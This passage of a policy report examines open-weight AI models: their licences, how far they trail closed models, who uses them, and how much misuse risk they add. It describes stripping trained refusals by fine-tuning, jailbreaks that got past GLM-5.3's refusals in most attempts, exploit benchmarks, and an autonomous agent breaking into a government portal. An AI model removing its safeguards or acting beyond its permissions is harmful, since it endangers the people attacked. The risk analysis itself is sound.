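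Moonshot has a reasonable motive for the rule. In 2019 Amazon built its own version of MongoDB, a popular open-source database, and sold it through its cloud business. The head of the company behind MongoDB had already complained that cloud companies took all the value of open-source software and gave nothing back. Without its licence condition, Moonshot could lose customers to Amazon in the same way, leaving it less money to train the next Kimi. But the condition also reduces price competition somewhat today.

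Customers who use a model through a host may also have to accept other terms. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their outputs to build anything that competes with them. Moonshot's public licence has no such clause, so someone who downloads the weights is freer to build a rival than someone who uses the models through Databricks.

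The negotiations may also increase Washington's power. Interconnected cites the export-control lawyer Peter Harrell, who thinks it is unclear whether American courts would let the government stop people from downloading and using open weights, because the courts might treat the download as an exempt transfer of information. But a contract between an American host and Moonshot is clearly a business transaction, and it would become illegal if the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

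### Giving a model away to sell something else

Training a large model is expensive, so a company that gives one away usually expects to earn the money back elsewhere. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Suppose a customer will pay up to 10 dollars for an AI to do a job. If the model costs 6 dollars, the seller of computing can charge at most 4. If the model is free, the seller can charge up to 10, and customers who would pay only 5 become worth serving too.

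Widder and colleagues find the same strategy in older software. IBM invested a billion dollars in Linux in 1999, which helped it compete against Microsoft. Google released the Android phone system as open source and gained a large audience for its advertising. Meta published PyTorch, now the most widely used framework for building AI models, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that this made it easier to combine outside developers' work with Meta's products.

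A recent example is Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026 as its first open-weight model built in-house. International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) explains the release as a way to sell cloud services and Amazon's own chips, a business with annual revenue of more than 25 billion dollars. Customers can rent Ergo on Amazon's cloud, where Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* says it produces over 400 tokens a second on the company's Trainium3 chips. They can also run it themselves, but Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* notes that Amazon hasn't said what hardware that would take. Ergo's licence sets the same 20-million-dollar threshold for hosts as Moonshot's, which gives Amazon the protection that MongoDB lacked.

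None of this makes Ergo less useful to the people who download it. A commercial motive may even be more dependable than generosity, because Amazon has a reason to publish better models as long as free models help it sell computing. It would lose that reason if customers ran Ergo mainly on other companies' chips.

The evidence is mixed on whether such gifts entrench the giver. Android is the critics' strongest example. Britain's competition authority found in 2022 that Google and Apple had an effective duopoly in mobile systems. Android's open licence had encouraged competition among apps, but it hadn't made it easier to launch a rival operating system. Ergo ties its users down less, because a company that has fine-tuned the weights can move them to another cloud, and Ergo faces strong rivals from China. So far it seems to attract customers more than it locks them in.

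### Public and shared alternatives

If private companies control the scarce ingredients, governments and communities could supply their own. Switzerland has tried this with Apertus, a language model built by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 and updated it in July 2026. Its training text covers more than 1,800 languages. They published the data and training code along with the weights, so outsiders can check how the model was built and, with enough compute, rebuild it.

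Apertus meets most of the critics' objections, but it is less capable than the leading models. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as K3, and the first release was well behind the frontier. It also needs adapting for many uses. A Swiss hospital could reasonably choose it to translate patient leaflets, but would probably choose another model as a programming assistant.

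A bigger public model would need more public compute. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe pool publicly funded computing for researchers. Widder and colleagues warn that such programmes generally rent their capacity from the large cloud companies, so public money can strengthen the firms it was meant to offset. They name the French supercomputer that trained BLOOM as a rare exception.

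Public money also leaves open who decides what to build. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for showing how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation without handing them to an owner or a state. She distinguished a commons, whose members make and enforce rules for using it, from a resource that anyone can take from and nobody manages. In the communities that lasted, most of those affected by the rules could help change them, and those who benefited also contributed to the upkeep.

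By that standard K3 is not a commons, since its users neither set its rules nor pay for its successor. Copying a file doesn't wear it out, but someone has to keep paying for new data and training runs, and everyone would prefer that someone else did. Garrido-Merchán therefore wants communities to govern data and compute collectively, as well as models. He acknowledges that free-riding and the shortage of compute are serious obstacles, and none of his examples is a commons that has produced a frontier model.

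An essay published by the AI Now Institute proposes a larger role for governments. They would fund shared compute and open datasets, attach conditions such as open licences and public oversight to that funding, and enforce competition law against the largest companies. These measures address parts of the problem that releasing weights can't, but they would also give officials more influence over which models people build.

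Shared control can also mean publishing less. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, builds speech models for te reo Māori from recordings that local communities have given it. Its licence leaves those communities in charge of how the recordings are used. Much like the critics, it argues that many Māori lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so better-equipped outsiders would gain the most if it published the data.

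## How capable are open models, and who uses them?

Te Hiku Media fears that well-equipped outsiders gain the most from open technology. Researchers have measured how good open-weight models are and whose models people use, and their results can partly test this fear. The results also bear on how much pressure open models put on closed developers' prices.

### How far open models trail

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and measured its lag as the time since the most recent date when the leading model then was not clearly better.

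The result depends heavily on how Epoch defines "clearly better". Epoch recalculates the index many times with resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November. On scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. But the uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so Epoch's test can count an open model as matching a rival that scored slightly higher.

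If an open model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI compares this with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months seems to understate the lag. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025, so open models may have lost a little ground in early 2026.

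The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in cyberattack skills alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

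AISI also let the models attack simulated computer networks on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released.

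AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The measured lag also depends on the day chosen for the comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. This measures the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest, whereas Epoch's average includes days when the best open model was already weeks old. GLM-5.2 also scored well below the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable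 5, which scored 60.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | The same, if the open model must score higher | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on its release, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |

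Later general figures suggest a shorter lag. Raschka put it at two to three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026, below Epoch's average for the spring, though the two figures come from different indexes.

The later evidence on cyber skills is mixed. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 after its weights came out. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

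In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite this claim in a joint report of 20 November 2026. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months is within the range that AISI had measured in July, so the lag had hardly changed. The claim was newsworthy because an open model might have repeated the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April, which AISI had said its own results couldn't predict. But the claim comes from a competitor of Zhipu and concerns only one skill.

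### Why the practical gap may differ

Benchmarks can make open models look better than they are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. By that ratio, Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap would become nearly eight months, though the conversion is rough because the two sources use different sets of tests. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and benchmark comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test.

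Private tests can also understate how capable an open model is. To keep their questions secret, testers often send them to a third-party host that promises not to keep data. If the host has compressed the model badly, the testers are measuring a damaged copy. A comparison of hosts by He and Wen suggests that the effect could be large.

An average also hides weak spots. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If progress was steady, a seven-month lag would equal about 36 percentage points, a gap that anyone who needed the skill would notice. The same lag might make no practical difference in a field where progress had slowed.

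Many buyers care more about price than about a few months' delay. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost roughly 85 dollars with Opus 4.5, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, a user could make 71 with V4 Pro. Extra attempts help with jobs that a model sometimes gets right, but not with jobs it can't do at all.

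The saving is clearest for jobs that both models do reliably. On short tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. A company with thousands of such jobs has little reason to pay for a frontier model.

### Whose models people download

The most detailed record of open-model downloads comes from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the company's weekly download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, and the team used internal records more precise than the public counts.

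They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For the main comparisons, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models without really using them.

| Who made the model | Share of downloads, 2020–2025 | Share for models created August 2024–August 2025 |
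| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Chinese organisations | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| American organisations | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| British organisations | 5.7% | 3.6% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply, first as volunteers adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion and later as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models became popular. Among models from the last year of the study, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads.

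The large share of unaffiliated users and online groups partly reflects how downloads are credited. The most downloaded source in the final year, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, a group that converts other developers' models into formats that run on personal computers. If it compresses a DeepSeek model and someone downloads the result, the download counts towards the group's share. Longpre and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, crediting downloads to the maker of the original model. The share of developers outside the top twenty still rose from about 20% to more than half, so downloads did spread towards smaller makers. The researchers nevertheless warn that DeepSeek and Qwen could be the start of a new concentration.

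They also found that the share of downloads going to models whose makers disclosed the training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a hobbyist may download ten and hardly use them. The table also lists the countries of the models' makers, so the figures don't show where the downloaders live or whether they are students or banks.

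Chinese models kept spreading after August 2025, when the logs end. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models built from Qwen, more than from any other model family.

### What OpenRouter's traffic can show

OpenRouter's figures are a closer measure of actual use because they count the tokens that models process for its customers. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* calculates that monthly volume rose from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion in August 2026. Chinese models overtook American ones in mid-March 2026 and handled almost two-thirds of the traffic in July. Free Chinese models made up only about 10% of the traffic, so free offers don't explain the lead.

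In the week ending 22 November, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and those six handled slightly over half the total. Two DeepSeek models alone accounted for 38%.

Not all Chinese models are open, however, and the House committees' report has a figure for open models specifically. According to the report, as cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60% of the tokens requested from the United States through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

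OpenRouter doesn't record the use of models that people run on their own servers, so the committees warn that its figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open models. But it also misses the many customers who buy directly from a closed developer or through a big cloud company, or who use a chatbot app. Journal du Net suspects that this is why OpenAI never came first in its monthly rankings. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because its customers and its choice of models are limited, and because it attracts traffic to models that are hard to get elsewhere. OpenRouter has under 1% of the market, and its omissions skew the figures in both directions, so they are weak evidence of the total share of open models. They are better evidence of a trend among customers who compare models and switch easily.

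Token counts also don't measure spending, because prices differ between models. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open models 70% to 90% cheaper than closed models of equal ability. Uren reports the committees' figure that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That figure is a maximum for models bought through a paid service, and the committees didn't calculate what it costs a company to run a model on its own hardware.

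Open models can handle most of the traffic but bring in a small share of the revenue, because they are cheaper. Nagle and Yue found that open models on OpenRouter in 2025 cost 16% as much per token as closed ones. At that ratio, if open models handled 60 of every 100 tokens and closed tokens cost a dollar each, customers would spend $40 on closed models and $9.60 on open ones, giving open models 19% of the revenue. If open models were 30 times cheaper than closed ones, their share would fall to about 5%. Yicai Global makes a similar point about Chinese developers, which lead in traffic but find it hard to earn money from it because customers still pay foreign rivals for high-value work.

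So a closed developer can keep most of the income even if it loses most of the traffic, and it can spend that income on training its next model. Buyers still gain from the low price. Market power has therefore shifted less than the token figures suggest, at least among customers who pay for the best models.

### Three American companies

The House committees also looked at individual companies, starting in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They later added the delivery company DoorDash. Their findings rely on documents, briefings and written answers from the companies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

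Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a US-based provider's servers. It uses them for an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and for a fine-tuned model that summarises support cases. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives these details from the committees' report and adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered less flexibility.

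DoorDash had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It told the committees that it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files.

Anysphere went further and built its own coding model, Composer 2, from a Chinese model. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that it started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Bot Mutiny's statement about payment does not cover Anysphere. When Composer 2 came out, Moonshot said that Anysphere was using K2.5 through the American host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership, so some money may have reached Moonshot.

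SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

The committees describe the cases as illustrative, so they don't show how common such use is. They do show that a developer may get little of the value its model creates. Alibaba paid to train Qwen, while Airbnb got a customer-service system and Airbnb's American provider got the hosting business. Airbnb can also keep that system if Alibaba stops publishing weights. According to the committees, Airbnb paid Alibaba nothing, though Alibaba may still benefit from more people knowing its models.

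### Builders outside the United States and China

Open weights also give smaller countries a starting point for their own models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, chose Qwen in late 2025 as the base for a version of Sea-Lion, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. In Japan, the AI companies ELYZA and ABEJA have trained Qwen further to produce models for Japanese users.

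Fine-tuning gave these builders limited control without their having to pay for the most expensive stage of training. Singapore's switch also shows that a national programme can replace an American base model with a Chinese one, and presumably change back.

The evidence from Africa is harder to interpret. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people there used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, but the estimate doesn't distinguish between use of DeepSeek's free chatbot and use of its downloaded weights. Much of the use may be through the chatbot, which runs on the company's own servers. A student in Lagos who uses the chatbot saves a subscription fee but has no more control than a ChatGPT customer. A developer in Nairobi who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on Swahili texts has much more control.

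### What investors seem to expect

Björkegren looked in the bond market for evidence of who gains. A bond's yield is the annual return that investors get for lending money. In theory, long-term yields rise when people expect to become much richer, because they have less reason to save, and when companies want to borrow more. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of important AI models, nearly all of them closed.

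Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Long-term yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. When he combined the two groups, the effects roughly cancelled out. The periods around different releases often overlapped, so he also used a regression to separate their effects and found a similar pattern.

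Björkegren says investors may expect open models to spread the gains across more companies, or to make companies borrow so that they can run AI themselves. He found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models, or between models nearer to and further from the frontier, so the licence seemed to matter more than a model's country of origin or quality.

The result could still be a coincidence. Forty-seven releases are a small sample, and the method assumes that their timing is unrelated to other economic news. In some tests, Björkegren couldn't clearly distinguish the rise around open releases from the general trend. Share prices of American technology companies may also have done worse around open releases, which would fit the idea that open models reduce their profits, but he considers those results too noisy to support much confidence. Even a solid result would show only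 what investors expected, and they could be wrong about who benefits.

### Wider use, and a smaller gain in control

Open models have clearly spread the use of AI, but they have spread control over it less. How much control users gain depends on how they use the model. Someone who sends requests to DeepSeek's own service gains only a cheaper supplier. Airbnb can keep its customised model and move it to another host. Anysphere and AI Singapore can also make a new product from the weights, but none of these users has a say in what Alibaba or Moonshot trains next.

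Access to open models also gives companies much more control than it gives individuals. Airbnb can test several models, hire engineers to adapt one and threaten to leave a supplier. A guest using its support assistant can't choose the model and may not know that it came from Alibaba. Guests benefit if the answers improve or if competition forces Airbnb to pass on its savings, but the available figures don't show whether either has happened. This is close to what Te Hiku Media feared, although Airbnb can benefit without making its guests worse off.

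Open models have let more individuals make and alter AI tools, though mainly those with technical skills. Unaffiliated users made the models behind a third of recent Hugging Face downloads, and volunteers prepare compressed versions that people can run on ordinary computers.

The move from American to Chinese models mostly transfers influence from one group of large developers to another. It helps the public to the extent that it adds suppliers. A Brazilian company that can choose between American and Chinese models is less exposed to a decision in Washington or Beijing than one with a single source. If DeepSeek's lead on OpenRouter grew until few rivals remained, buyers would lose some of that protection.

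## How much does open release add to the danger of misuse?

A company that downloads a model gains some protection from decisions in Washington or Beijing. So does a criminal, who can also remove the refusals the developer trained into it. But criminals already have search engines, ordinary hacking software, stolen passwords and, with some effort, closed models. A fair estimate of the danger added by a release should count only the harm they could not have done without it.

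### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it:

marginal risk = E[harm with the release] − E[harm without the release]

E stands for expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Both terms account for existing tools, closed models and the models that other developers will probably release later.

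Suppose criminals would carry out 100 break-ins next year without a certain model and 140 with it, but defenders use the same model to prevent 15 of the 140. That leaves 125 break-ins, so the marginal risk is 25, even if criminals use the model in all 125. If a rival is going to publish an equally good model four months later anyway, the release adds risk only during those four months, and the marginal risk falls to about 8.

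That last step is sound for one developer but misleading when several take it at once. If three companies are about to publish equally good models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing, because the other two will release theirs anyway. Together, the three releases still add 25 break-ins a year. A government that can influence all three companies should use the combined figure.

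Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who warns of a danger to name the threat and describe the risk and defences that exist without open models. The person should then show what risk open models add, assess how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to the research then available on cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, they found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk.

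The added danger also depends on who the attacker is. A state weapons laboratory may gain nothing from a model that would help an amateur a great deal, so test results are hard to interpret unless the testers say which kind of attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that testers specify six things about the attacker in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

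### How the comparison has changed since 2024

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, published a review, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions on future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it.

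A year later the best open models from China were still well behind on hacking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model tested solved over 20% more cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. An attacker who could get hacking help from a closed model had little reason to prefer DeepSeek.

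By July 2026, however, the same institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reporting that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). AISI's short tests found the same. Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. In August, Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, did better still.

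Kapoor and colleagues' method still applies to these models, but their 2024 conclusion rests on tests of much weaker ones. The baseline, what attackers could do without the release, has also changed, because each strong open model adds to the tools they already have. GLM-5.3 therefore adds less danger now that Kimi K3 is available than it would have added a year earlier.

### Why safeguards come off

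Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This training suppresses harmful knowledge without erasing it. The refusals and the knowledge are both stored in the model's weights, which anyone with a copy can change. A modest amount of further training, or a direct edit to the weights, can weaken the refusals while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact.

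Anthropic's researchers removed safeguards from GLM-5.3, and the altered version refused less while still performing most normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee put the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars in compute.

Running the largest models also takes expensive hardware, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that well-resourced attackers will be the main danger at the frontier. It adds that one person can share an altered copy of a model with many others, who then need neither the skill nor the money to make their own. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

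Since nobody can recall these copies, an open developer has to find dangerous abilities before release. The framework therefore recommends stricter risk thresholds for open models. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, co-wrote that advice with Concordia AI.

### Cyberattacks in the laboratory

Anthropic was the American developer that made the September finding on Zhipu's newest model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in the spring. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages into working attacks. Zhipu published its own scores, which eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares with those of Anthropic's newer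 Mythos 5. Irregular, a security research firm, ran a third set of tests, described in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Test | Reported by | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete exploits, ExploitBench | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Full takeover of a program's execution | Anthropic | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6: none |
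| Finding flaws, CyberGym | Zhipu | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Overall score, ExploitBench | Zhipu | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack tasks done in six hours, ExploitGym | Zhipu | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Multi-stage network attacks | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on different tests |

The two ExploitBench results look inconsistent, probably because the overall score also gives credit for partial progress toward a working attack. The difference between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.3 was about as good as the model Anthropic had held back in April and clearly worse than the best closed models of its time. It had caught up at finding flaws but was still behind at exploiting them.

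Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a reason to make GLM-5.3 sound alarming, but Zhipu agrees with Anthropic about the model's capability. In its description of *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu says that the model's cyber ability developed faster than the company expected, and that the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests. CAISI independently called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, though about four months behind the leading American systems.

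The findings on safeguards have less independent support. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is consistent with Irregular's tests, in which GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks.

Attacks can also be cheap. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. According to Kumari, the model combined the flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of model work and 20 minutes of human attention. Even after a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix, so cheaper exploits leave people less time to update.

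The marginal risk depends on what an attacker could have used in August if Zhipu had kept the weights. Ordinary criminals couldn't get Mythos Preview, so the relevant comparison is with Kimi K3. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, while Zhipu reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The figures come from different testers, so the difference is only a rough guide, but GLM-5.3 seems to have given attackers a real improvement over anything they could already download.

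All of these tests took place in isolated environments, and criminals may be slow to use the same abilities. In June, a threat analyst told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that attackers could build their own tools with GLM-5.2 instead of buying purpose-built malicious models or stolen access to closed models from other criminals. But another expert in the article said much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks was still poor, and few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

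### The South Korean bank breaches

Between late September and early October 2026, someone stole customer data from several South Korean financial firms. The House committees call the thefts an early warning about Chinese open-weight models, and the public evidence supports part of that description.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that Yegaram Savings Bank lost data on about 40,000 customers and Shinhan Bank on 25,727. The other five firms lost at most about 2,600 records between them, so these two breaches account for about 96% of the total. The stolen records included incomes and loan limits, which are useful to fraudsters who phone customers pretending to be the bank. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission said there was no sign that the thieves had taken data they could use directly for payments.

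The attackers seem to have avoided the banks' core systems. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) describes repeated probing of less-protected entry points used by staff, contractors and loan agents. One likely technique was trying usernames and passwords leaked elsewhere, which criminals did long before language models existed.

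Most of what is public about the AI comes from a 7 October report by the American security firm CrowdStrike, which linked the campaign to ARTEX, a free program from China that searches for weaknesses in networks. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* explains that ARTEX connects to a separate language model, which can be open or closed. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 for further work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They also asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data.

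CrowdStrike did not name a culprit, but it concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* notes that the Korean authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

It is therefore reasonable to say that an attacker used open-weight models in a campaign that did real harm, but much harder to say that the harm would have been smaller if DeepSeek had kept its weights private. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a proxy or reseller, so they may never have downloaded the weights. People resell access to closed models too, and this attacker evidently had access to some of those models. But public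 weights let a reseller run a model with no oversight from its developer, which a reseller of Claude cannot do. It is not known whether a reseller did so in the Korean case.

Closed models have also caused incidents without any criminal involved. According to The Business Times, Australia said that an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal in June. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this, but it meant OpenAI could still change the system or switch it off.

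Counting known incidents is a poor way to compare the misuse of open and closed models, because misuse of open models is harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues point to growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, but much of it comes from AI companies' own security analyses. A company can spot criminals on its own service, but nobody monitors a model running on a private machine. In the Korean case, investigators learned which models the attacker used because the attacker had left session records on publicly accessible servers. A more careful attacker might have left no evidence of using an open model.

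### Biology

A pandemic could kill millions, so even a tiny change in its probability matters. If a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by one in a million, it would add ten expected deaths a year, while an increase of one in ten thousand would add a thousand. No experiment can measure probabilities that small, so researchers instead test, for example, whether a model can match an expert's knowledge or help a beginner in the laboratory.

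OpenAI ran the first kind of test before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained it further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. They then compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for high risk, and with open models that had already been released.

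The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 overall. On questions about practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, it was only 1.2 percentage points behind, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially.

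This was a proper marginal-risk test, with a determined attacker and a realistic baseline. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it is easier to test a model's answers to questions about laboratory work than to test the work itself. Small increases in risk can also add up if every developer compares its model only with those already available. If ten developers each release a model 2% more capable than the last, the tenth is about 22% more capable than the model they started from.

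*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 beginners working in a laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

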